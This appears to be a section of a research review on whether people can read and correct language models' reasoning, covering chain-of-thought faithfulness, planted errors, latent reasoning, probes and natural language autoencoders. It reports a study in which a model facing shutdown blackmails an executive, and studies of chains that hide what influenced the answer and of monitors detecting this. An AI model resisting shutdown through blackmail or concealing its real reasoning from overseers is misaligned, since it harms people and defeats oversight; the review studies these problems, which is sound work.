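Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports the factors that led to the answer. Young traces doubts about faithfulness to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who put misleading cues in prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in a similar way. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains were also longer than the faithful ones, so extra detail does not make a chain more trustworthy.

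Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of hints that a model acknowledged, among those that had swayed it, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

These percentages depend heavily on the classifier. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer. A search for set phrases rated 74.4% faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the rest raised the figure to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave 69.7%. The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. The looser methods counted any mention of the hint, whereas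 Claude had to decide whether the model had treated it as a reason. The higher figures are still relevant to correcting answers, because a bare mention of the hint may be enough to make a reader suspicious.

If the text leaves out the hint, the person may find no false line to rewrite, because each step can look reasonable while the real cause is elsewhere in the prompt. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that doesn't rely on the model acknowledging the hint. Researchers change the factor presented as decisive in the chain and check whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implied. The paper suggests using the same test as a training objective. Ordinary training can make reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which rewarding models only for correct answers reduced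 faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy.

### Whether the answer depends on the text

A chain of thought can contain sound reasoning and still have no influence on the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this in Claude models by cutting their chains short, adding mistakes to them and paraphrasing them. According to Young, these edits changed the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

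Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, link this variation to difficulty. They stopped two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, partway through their reasoning and made them answer at once. A second model read the same partial text and reported whether it contained an answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the models' early answers usually matched their final ones long before the second model could find any answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the early answers began close to chance and improved gradually. DeepSeek-R1's text reflected this improvement as it happened, but GPT-OSS 120B's text still lagged somewhat behind its early answers.

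When a model reaches its answer early, much of its written reasoning is unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning early and saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Editing the reasoning might still work in these cases, because an edited step could change the answer.

Experiments on single steps also give mixed results. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step by its causal contribution to the answer. On competition mathematics, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, had almost no effect. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved the performance of the models tested. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering any one step rarely made a meaningful difference, and attributes this to the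 model's ability to recover the answer from other steps. The effect of an edit also depends on its position. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a study in which steps lost their causal influence 70% to 85% of the way through the chain.

Redundancy is a problem mainly when someone changes one line and leaves the rest. In the duck problem, if a person corrects line 1 but keeps lines 2 and 3, the chain given to the model still ends in $20. Deleting the later lines avoids this, though the model can write the deleted content again.

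Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how often that happens by drawing many continuations from chosen points in a chain. Their main test puts a model in charge of a company's email. The model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair, and it sometimes responds with blackmail. Sentences in which the model declared that its own survival came first disappeared after one to four attempts at removal, and their absence hardly affected the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. (Other work, including *Thought Anchors* (2025), uses resampling to map how one sentence influences later ones.)

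Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent the blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. When they wrote the sentences themselves, the model changed its immediate plan in about 65% of cases, but the overall rate of blackmail barely changed. They had far more success when they sampled candidate sentences from the model at the insertion point and used those with the intended meaning. Some of these insertions eliminated the blackmail entirely. However, this method limits a person to sentences the model might have written anyway. It also takes many runs, and they consider it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

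In mathematics, by contrast, handwritten insertions changed the model's immediate plan more often than resampled ones (65% versus 55%), and the model ignored them less often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. On this evidence, people can correct a model's mathematics in their own words more easily than its judgements.

### Planted errors and overridden corrections

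Phan and colleagues studied how models respond to a wrong step inserted into their reasoning. For each question in two mathematics tests, GPT-5 wrote the beginning of a solution, made an arithmetic mistake at the earliest plausible point and stopped. The researchers placed this text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model finish. They called the resulting tests GSM8K-Error and MATH500-Error, and scored the conclusion of the reasoning separately from the final answer.

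Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake in its reasoning in 43% of cases on GSM8K-Error and 82% on the harder MATH500-Error. Three smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 did so in fewer than 6% of cases on GSM8K-Error. But in another 55% to 77% of cases, their reasoning ended in a wrong result and they still gave the right answer, which Phan and colleagues call hidden self-correction. On MATH500-Error, the three models did this in 41% to 58% of cases. In the duck problem, for example, one of them reasoned from 3 + 4 = 6 to $20 and then answered $18.

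The table shows how often wrong reasoning preceded a right answer on GSM8K, with and without the planted error, and in several variations of the experiment.

| Model | No planted error | Planted error | Newly written problems | Question removed | Reasoning stopped after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2% | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 80.5% |
| R1-8B | 1.9% | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 67.3% |
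| R1-14B | 0.5% | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 77.6% |
| R1-32B | 0.5% | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 80.1% |

Because the problems were newly written, the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Phan and colleagues removed the question to test whether the models were ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem afresh, and they conclude that this does not explain the result. But the faulty reasoning in their example repeats that Janet eats three eggs and bakes with four, so a model could still redo the sum without seeing the question. The correction is also partly visible, since the final answer in the printed examples includes the line 3 + 4 = 7, although it does not mention that the reasoning had said otherwise.

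Von Recum and colleagues changed the reasoning chains of nine open-weight models at five different points and had each model continue its own chain eight times after each change. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step from another model, while others added random text or a false statement. In most settings, the majority of the eight continuations still reached a correct answer on nearly all problems. The strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row. Recovering from a wrong step made the chain between 9% and 32% longer for eight of the nine models.

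The models often recovered by writing words such as "Wait" and checking the inserted step. They sometimes did this with correct steps too. In one example, a model questioned a correct line, worked through a case and then accepted it. Rewording was riskier than some outright errors. When the researchers had a chain paraphrased without changing its meaning, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. The paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, and the model continued in the same assured style. Tidying the prose while correcting a chain might therefore make the answer worse.

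These checks seem to depend on a step's content rather than on whether someone inserted it. Napa and colleagues told models that their reasoning might have been altered and asked whether it had been. The models did only slightly better than chance, often even when the researchers had deleted half the chain. When told that a step had been paraphrased or removed, they located the change less than 10% of the time.

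Recovering from planted errors makes a model more reliable but could make it harder to control. Suppose Janet baked with only three eggs today, and a person who knows this changes line 1 to 3 + 3 = 6. The correct answer is now $20, but a model that checks the line against the question may go back to four eggs and answer $18, which counted as a recovery when the 6 was a mistake. The tendency to repair errors can therefore override a correction, particularly when the person has information that the model lacks.

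That risk is an inference from the experiments, which planted errors and did not test true corrections that contradicted the question. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that every model had already solved, so their results show models returning to answers they could reach unaided. Zhou and colleagues warn of the reverse problem, in which a model follows a user's mistaken edit and invents a justification for it. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes three edits to one faulty chain that show how unpredictable the outcome can be. After one edit, the model accepted the new claim but went wrong elsewhere. After another, it rejected the claim and made a new error. After the third, it accepted the claim, corrected a second mistake and reached the right answer.

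### If the text is not the reasoning

The evidence so far raises a serious objection to premise 2. If models leave out what influenced them, settle on answers early and give answers that contradict their own working, the text is often not the reasoning, and editing it only appears to give people control. The example of the model that worked out $20 but answered $18 is consistent with Kalwar's claim that a correct answer does not depend on a correct trace.

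Macar and colleagues reply with evidence from unfaithful chains. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 chains in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first few sentences of the chain and let the model continue. The more of the chain they supplied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, even though the hint was no longer in the prompt. The hint still influenced the answer through text that never mentioned it, an effect Macar and colleagues call "nudged reasoning".

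Macar and colleagues found something similar in hiring decisions. A candidate's ethnicity or gender almost never appears in a model's assessment of a CV. Yet when the team compared assessments of the same CVs under names suggesting a Black woman or a White man, the sentences in the chain of thought accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions.

So people can still act on a partly faithful chain, but correcting it can take more than rewriting one line. In the hinted questions, the bias usually built up gradually rather than coming from a single sentence. A person might have to discard most of the chain, or remove the hint and start again.

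Premise 2 therefore holds best for problems that a model cannot solve without writing out its steps. These are also the problems on which silent reasoning tends to lose the most accuracy. For easy questions, internalisation may take away little control, because editing the steps would not have changed much. Which problems need written steps can change as models improve. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family reached their MMLU answers earlier in the chain, and GPT-6 Astra can solve much longer mathematics problems without written reasoning than its predecessor could. Editing may therefore become less effective even in models that still write out every step.

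## Reading hidden reasoning after the fact

Suppose a model working out 12 × 3 silently gets an intermediate step wrong, representing 20 where it should represent 30. To correct it, a person first has to find the vector that encodes that value. Researchers can recover steps like these from small models on short arithmetic problems, but mostly when the model has answered correctly. They can also detect some faults without recovering the steps, but this seldom shows which step to change.

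### Four ways to read a hidden state

To score the possible next tokens, a language model multiplies its last hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token. The logit lens applies the same multiplication to a hidden state that the model would not normally convert into text:

$$\text{scores} = W_U h.$$

The reader then looks at the tokens with the highest scores. This needs no training and very little computing power, but it shows only single tokens. If the vocabulary splits a number into several tokens, the lens shows only part of the number.

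*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example from a Coconut model in which anyone who knows the problem can follow the whole solution through the lens. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, so her 3 crosswords take 10 × 3 = 30 minutes and her 8 sudokus take 5 × 8 = 40, for a total of 70. The lens puts 3 and 10 near the top of the list for the first latent step, and 30 at the top for the second. The fourth step has 5 and 8 near the top, the fifth has 40, and the hidden state after the sixth has 70.

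A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and answers one question about it, such as whether the model is making a mistake. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers train a probe on hidden states that they have already labelled, so they must decide in advance what to look for and have some way of getting the labels.

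*SIM-CoT* describes a decoder that learns alongside the model whose reasoning it reads. The decoder is a second language model. It receives one latent step $z_k$ and nothing else, and has to write out the matching step $s_k$ from a written solution. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\phi(s_k \mid z_k)$$

together with the usual loss on the answer. Here $\phi$ stands for the decoder's weights. The gradient of this loss also flows back into the main model, which therefore learns to produce vectors that the decoder can read. The developer can leave the decoder out when the model is in use, so it adds nothing to the running cost, or can keep it to inspect the steps.

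This training also improved accuracy on GSM8K, from 36.6% to 44.8% for GPT-2 with Coconut, but by only 0.6 points for CODI. Without it, Coconut's accuracy fell to 12.5% when the number of latent steps rose to five. Its latent vectors became almost identical, and the logit lens decoded them mostly as numbers, with hardly any plus or minus signs. In this case, making the steps more readable also made the model more accurate, which counts against the idea that silent reasoning must trade readability for accuracy.

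Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences and need no labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic. An autoencoder of this kind consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser takes a hidden state $h$ in place of a word and writes a short description $z$. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

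$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the hidden state encodes. The training therefore counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

This loss does not require the description to be readable. The researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. The finished autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

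### Whether the model uses its latent steps

Reading latent steps is useful only if the answer depends on them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this with early stopping. They took GPT-2 models trained with Coconut and CODI, which normally take six latent steps, and stopped the reasoning after zero to five steps. For each problem, they recorded how many steps the model needed before it reached its usual answer and kept it.

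In one problem, Baldur fetches 5 pails of water every morning and 6 every afternoon, with 5 litres in each. With no latent steps or only one, the model answers 85. It gives the correct answer, 55, after two steps, changes to 165 after three, and settles on 55 from the fourth of its six steps onwards.

On GSM8K, the latent models generally settled on an answer after half to two-thirds of their steps. On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the logic puzzles on which latent reasoning had looked strongest, they rarely needed any steps. GPT-2 with written reasoning needed 46% of its steps on PrOntoQA and 92% on ProsQA. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports the same contrast between GSM8K and ProsQA. Removing every latent step from Coconut lowered its accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA and from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K.

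Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's latent steps on the logic puzzles as a search through several paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept that the model may still search when it has all six steps, but their results show that it doesn't have to, and can in effect answer these puzzles in a single pass. Someone who decoded the steps perfectly would therefore be reading vectors that the model didn't need to reach its answer.

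### Recovering the expected solution

On GSM8K, where the latent steps do matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured how often the logit lens reveals a complete solution. They represented each known solution as a tree. In Carmen's problem, 70 branches into 30 and 40, then 30 branches into 10 and 3, and 40 into 5 and 8. A program starts at the answer, 70, and searches the ten highest-ranked tokens at earlier positions for 30 and 40. It then searches even earlier positions for the branches of each number it finds. The solution counts as recovered only if every number appears in a suitable order.

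Most problems have more than one valid solution, so the researchers collected up to ten for each, with a median of five. They also ran a more lenient search that did not require the model to encode numbers already given in the question.

| Share of solutions recovered | Coconut, right answers | Coconut, wrong answers | CODI, right answers | CODI, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solution | 54% | 19% | 5% | 2% |
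| Any known solution | 65% | 24% | 8% | 4% |
| Any known solution, with numbers from the question allowed | 93% | 36% | 71% | 24% |

CODI depends heavily on the generous version because its latent steps seem to hold intermediate results but not the numbers given in the question, at least not where the lens can show them. To check whether ten tokens at each position could spell out almost any solution by chance, the researchers searched the same vectors for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. For correctly answered problems, they found at least one of five such solutions only 7% of the time with Coconut and 2% with CODI.

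So when these models get an answer right, they usually seem to calculate roughly what a person would have written. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that the true share is higher than they measured, because their search caused some of the failures they examined. In a problem about three people's crabs, Coconut merged two additions into one, a valid shortcut that was missing from the list of solutions. In another problem, the known solution wrote 30% as 30 ÷ 100, while the model's vector showed only 30.

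Recovery also became less frequent on longer problems, where written steps matter most. For correctly answered problems, the recovery rate fell from 99% at two steps to 38% at five with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. The five-step figures are imprecise because they come from only 13 and 20 problems, but the rate was already falling at four steps.

These results are encouraging for understanding how the models work, but much less so for correcting them. People look for a faulty step when the answer is wrong, but the search succeeds least often in those cases. For slightly more than half of the wrong answers, the right answer was not among the top ten candidates at the answer position, so the search could not start.

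The figures for wrong answers also measure only how often traces of the *right* solution remain in a model that went wrong. To make a correction, a person needs to see the wrong solution, which the program does not look for.

The lens sometimes does show where the reasoning went wrong. In one problem, Bailey receives an allowance of $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The correct working is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. At Coconut's second latent step, 40 ranks first. At the fifth, 140 ranks first and 60 ranks eighth, and the model answers 140. A person can see that the model multiplied correctly and then added when it should have subtracted, just as they could with a written chain.

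But that diagnosis depends on knowing which numbers to look for. Each position also yields tokens such as "whereas", "David" and 1440, and the program picks out the relevant ones only because it has the right solution beforehand. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their method cannot discover a solution nobody has listed. Developers can therefore use it on test problems with known solutions, but it doesn't help someone with a new problem. That person could check a written chain if they knew arithmetic, without having already solved the problem.

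### Readable numbers that may not explain the answer

The logit lens can also mislead people when the numbers it shows are correct. A vector may contain 30 because the model uses it in the next step, or because training left it there with no effect on the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tests for this difference with control models that lack the mechanism thought to produce the pattern.

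The most informative control follows Coconut's training schedule but replaces the latent steps with a row of learned vectors that is the same for every question, so no hidden state is fed back in. On ProsQA, this model showed the same apparent search as Coconut, with probability gradually concentrating on the correct path. On GSM8K, correct intermediate results could be read from its positions even more often than from CODI's, yet it solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%. Intermediate results were therefore readable without latent reasoning, and how often they were readable did not track how well a model reasoned.

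Another control used Coconut's feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages. It solved 30.8% of the GSM8K problems with its latent steps and 39.1% after the researchers removed those steps. Someone could have decoded the steps without noticing that they lowered the model's accuracy.

In the study, most models lost a lot of accuracy on arithmetic without latent steps, and the steps' influence was often concentrated in a few directions within each vector. But the lens picks up whichever directions line up with words, which may not be the ones that affect the answer. The paper recommends treating latent steps as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation" until an intervention shows what they do. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's comparison with solutions to other problems rules out coincidence, but it cannot show that the model used the solution it contained.

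These findings mostly concern GPT-2-sized models trained separately for each task. Written steps can also have no effect on the answer, as the earlier experiments on removing them showed. But a person can test a written step by rewriting it in plain language, while testing a latent step requires deciding what to put in its place.

### Detecting reliance on a hint

The strongest evidence against premise 3 comes from a study that mostly bypasses the steps. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) asked whether a monitor can tell that a model relied on a hint, and whether this is harder when the model reasons silently.

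They added a remark to each question in which the user suggests an answer and asks what the model thinks. The suggested answer was correct. If $\hat{y}_1$ is the model's answer with the hint, $\hat{y}_0$ its answer without the hint, and $y_{\text{hint}}$ the suggestion, then the model relied on the hint when

$$\hat{y}_1 \neq \hat{y}_0 \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}_1 = y_{\text{hint}}.$$

The monitor sees only the run with the hint, so it cannot compare the two answers. Using correct hints makes the task harder. A model would rarely reach a wrong hint's answer on its own, so a match would usually show that it had used the hint, whereas a model that matches a correct hint may have solved the problem itself.

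The researchers compared four versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One gave no reasoning, one wrote out its steps, one used CODI, and one used CODI with SIM-CoT's step-by-step training. They tested each on GSM8K and on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. At first, some of the models did not rely on hints. The two latent models did much worse on GSM8K with a correct hint than without one, and CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7%. So the researchers fine-tuned all four models to use hints, and saved copies along the way that relied on them to different degrees. By the end, accuracy with the hint was above 90%, and accuracy without it had barely changed.

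Some monitors were language models fine-tuned to read the question and any available text, which for the latent models could include tokens from the logit lens or steps from SIM-CoT's decoder. Other monitors were probes that read the hidden states at the answer. The table gives their scores averaged over the saved copies, on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These values are calculated from the scores that Ferreira and colleagues report on other test sets and the differences between those scores and the original ones.

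| Test and what the monitor reads | No reasoning | Written steps | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, question and visible output | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K, the same plus logit lens | – | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GSM8K, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ECQA, question and visible output | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ECQA, the same plus logit lens | – | – | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| ECQA, probe | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

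On GSM8K, the probe did equally well on every model, so hiding the reasoning barely affected its performance. The monitor that read text did best on the model with written steps, because when that model relied on a hint, its steps often contradicted its answer. In one chain, the model calculated 16 ÷ 20 × 100 = 80 and then gave 60 as its answer. The last calculated step contradicted the answer in 79% of cases where the model had relied on the hint, but in only 4% of the others.

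Commonsense questions left fewer such contradictions, 7% against 26%, because a model can write a plausible reason for almost any option. Reading its reasoning therefore helped little. To confirm this explanation, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with chains from unrelated questions, which forced a mismatch. The text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the model reasons in text. If that holds generally, premise 3 is too strong. People who can run the model and train a probe on it can still detect this kind of fault when the reasoning is silent. On commonsense questions, a probe on a silent model even did better than a monitor reading written reasoning. Yuan and colleagues had similarly found that a classifier could identify errors in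 written chains far better from the hidden states than from the text.

The scores need careful interpretation, however, because on GSM8K a monitor that saw only the question, the hint and CODI's answer already scored 0.81. Reading the hidden states raised the score to about 0.9, so much of the information must come from the question itself, perhaps from how hard it looks. SIM-CoT's decoder was a poor source of text for the monitor. On ECQA, it produced the same empty phrase about "People" for every latent step.

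The decoder's output on arithmetic was more varied but often wrong. For a problem in which James delivers 600 newspapers, 198 of them to one district and 209 to another, the decoder wrote 1980 − 198 = 1710 and 198 + 100 = 278. Both calculations are wrong, and neither is part of the solution. The hint had already supplied the answer, so the model may not have been working it out. Even so, a person who treated the decoder's text as the model's reasoning would have corrected steps the model may never have taken.

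The monitors also transferred unevenly. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, most scores fell only slightly. On SIQA, which asks about social situations, the probe's score dropped to 0.74 for CODI and to 0.53, about chance, for SIM-CoT, compared with 0.76 for the model with written steps and 0.88 for the model with no reasoning. A developer relying on the original SIM-CoT score would not have known that the probe failed on SIQA.

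The study is also limited to one model with a billion parameters, one kind of hint, and a reliance on hints that the researchers had trained into the model. Most importantly for correction, it tests whether people can detect a fault, not whether they can repair it. For a hint, detection is nearly enough, since a person can delete the hint and ask again. If the fault is a 20 that should have been 30, a probe can flag an error, but the person still has to find the wrong number. Moving to silent reasoning seems to reduce people's ability to detect errors much less than their ability to locate them.

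### Descriptions in plain English

Natural language autoencoders might fill that gap, since they produce open-ended descriptions and don't require a known solution or a question chosen in advance. They have already helped people correct a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared. This led them to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

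The same descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbaliser may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for themes and check important findings by other methods.

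Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in how training scores descriptions. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the hidden state, but the description could still be wrong about what the state does. They apply this to one of Anthropic's main findings, that Claude sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. When researchers made the prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned tests less often, as expected. But a hidden state that only registered how artificial a prompt looked would have produced the same change.

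Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, put a related worry to the test on a published autoencoder for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. He used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor. It turned a candidate description $c$ into a vector, and he scored the description by how closely that vector pointed in the same direction as the true hidden state:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(R(c), h).$$

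This favours the autoencoder, because a human monitor never sees $h$ and did not train alongside the verbaliser.

The verbaliser's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the description so that it no longer matched the conversation, in one case by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

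This is because changing one token moved the reconstruction by an average of 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction of the original description already missed the true hidden state by 22 degrees. Most of that movement was also sideways, neither toward nor away from the true state. The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to truth. A false claim increased the error by only 0.06 degrees on average, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

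The experiment shows that the reconstruction score is a poor way to catch a false detail in a description. It does not measure how often the verbaliser writes something false, because Denamganaï took its descriptions as true and edited them to make the false ones. He tested only claims that a person could check against the conversation, and used only one autoencoder. True and false claims about what a model is calculating or planning may be easier or harder to tell apart. Still, the result is a bad sign for correction, because a faulty step often differs from the right one by a single number. For example, "the model adds 6 and 20" and "the model adds 6 and 30" are as close in wording as his trademark and copyright descriptions.

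*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested what the descriptions reveal about Qwen3-8B, with mixed results. Qwen was better at identifying the period of a book, the age of a blogger or the native language of an essay's writer when given descriptions of its hidden states than when given the text. So the autoencoder can reveal information that is present in the model's hidden states but missing from its direct answers.

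It was less convincing on the question Ferreira and colleagues had asked. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen a series of 30 exam questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. They had another model judge from the descriptions whether the mark had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Ferreira and colleagues' probe results make that unlikely as a general rule, but the probes were trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect.

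Another test came close to examining silent reasoning. Qwen had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, and a judge checked whether any of five descriptions of its hidden state named a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. Naming a technique would not prove that Qwen had used it. The results improved early in training and then declined, although the reconstructions kept getting better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that because the description has limited room, details that help rebuild the vector may replace ones useful to a human reader.

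Activation oracles, which are tools that answer questions about hidden states, have had similar trouble. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle asked to predict the answers to silent arithmetic problems made up numbers regardless of the problem.

Some of these faults look fixable. An ordinary autoencoder reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and can miss an intermediate result that is clearer at another depth. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser 28 layers at once, it became better at detecting concepts they had planted early in the model. They also reduced false claims by using another model to reward accurate statements and penalise inaccurate ones during the last 50 rounds of training. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, it described a passage about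 a university's Korean language programme as an announcement "involving Korean language or cultural participation". The scoring model can check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so the training does not directly reward correct descriptions of a hidden calculation.

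## Changing hidden reasoning during a run

Someone who has found the vector in which a silent model holds 20 where it should hold 30 still has to put in the right number. Researchers have changed latent steps in many ways, and the answers often change too. But most of these experiments push the reasoning in a general direction. A few replace one intermediate result with another, but they copy the new vector from a different run that already contains the desired value.

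### Steering and correcting

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, define an intervention on a latent step in much the same way as an edit to a written one. They run the model up to step $t$, overwrite its vector $h_t$ with another vector $\tilde h_t$, and let the model compute the rest. If $f_s$ is the computation at step $s$ and $g$ produces the answer, then

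$$\tilde h_s = f_s(\tilde h_{<s}, x) \quad \text{for } s > t, \qquad \tilde a = g(\tilde h_{1:T}, x).$$

The steps before $t$ stay as they were, and the researchers compare the new answer $\tilde a$ with the old one.

The effect of such an intervention depends on the new vector. Steering adds a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$, so that $\tilde h_t = h_t + \alpha v$. The direction might represent less hesitation or correct answers in general, and steering works if the model's behaviour shifts that way on average. Correcting replaces a false intermediate result in a particular problem with the true one, and works only if the final answer then follows from the new value. For 12 × 3, replacing an intermediate 20 with 30 should give 36. Inserting a deliberately wrong 40 is a stricter test, because the answer should then be 46. If the model still outputs 36, it has recomputed the answer from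 the question instead of using the edited value.

### Erasing one step at a time

Li and colleagues tested Coconut and CODI on three base models, GPT-2, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3 4B, each with six latent steps. They set one step's vector to zero and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, this flipped roughly 10% to 20% of answers in several settings, and sometimes more. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly flipped fewer than 10%. Some steps, often those in the middle, mattered much more than others. Coconut's answers generally flipped more often than CODI's, and answers from stronger base models flipped less often.

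These figures show that the steps affect the answers, but they give little evidence about whether changing a step can correct an error. The flip rate counts every changed answer, whether it went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A vector of zeros is also unlike the model's normal input, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may push the model outside its usual range, although average vectors and random noise gave a similar pattern across the steps. On commonsense questions, where flip rates are low, erasing a step rarely changes the answer, so repairing one may rarely change it either. The same applies to the logic puzzles that Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested.

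### Influence that skips steps

To find out where a change goes, Li and colleagues intervened at step $t$, stopped the model at a later step $s$, and measured how far its probabilities for the correct answer's tokens had moved. Their measure is

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p^{(s)}_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{do}(t)} \right) \right],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average runs over problems and over the tokens of the answer. Drawing an arrow for each step's strongest influence gives a graph of how the reasoning depends on itself.

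In written reasoning on GSM8K, each step mainly affected the next. For every base model, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps, compared with 33% if influence were spread evenly over the 15 possible pairs of steps. In latent reasoning, much more of the influence skipped intermediate steps. Coconut's early steps often affected the last one directly, while CODI's pattern of influence varied more between base models.

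For written reasoning, Li and colleagues divided the text into at most six segments and changed the hidden state at the end of each, without changing the words. The graph therefore compares the effects of changing hidden states in both kinds of reasoning, and does not show what happens when someone rewrites a line.

Skips make a local repair hard to contain because they send copies of a value along different routes, and there can be many routes. Suppose step 1 wrongly produces 20 and passes it to both step 2 and step 5. Someone who replaces the 20 in step 2 with 30 has corrected only one copy, so step 5 now receives 30 by one route and 20 by another. A strict chain of six steps has only one route from the first step to the last, but there are 16 if every step can directly affect every later one.

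The other difficulty is that a latent vector may hold more than the faulty number, so replacing it may also remove content that distant steps were using. A person can check an edited text line by line for accidental changes, but the vectors before and after a latent edit differ almost everywhere, and there is no easy way to tell which differences were intended. This is an inference from Li and colleagues' graphs, as they did not attempt any repairs.

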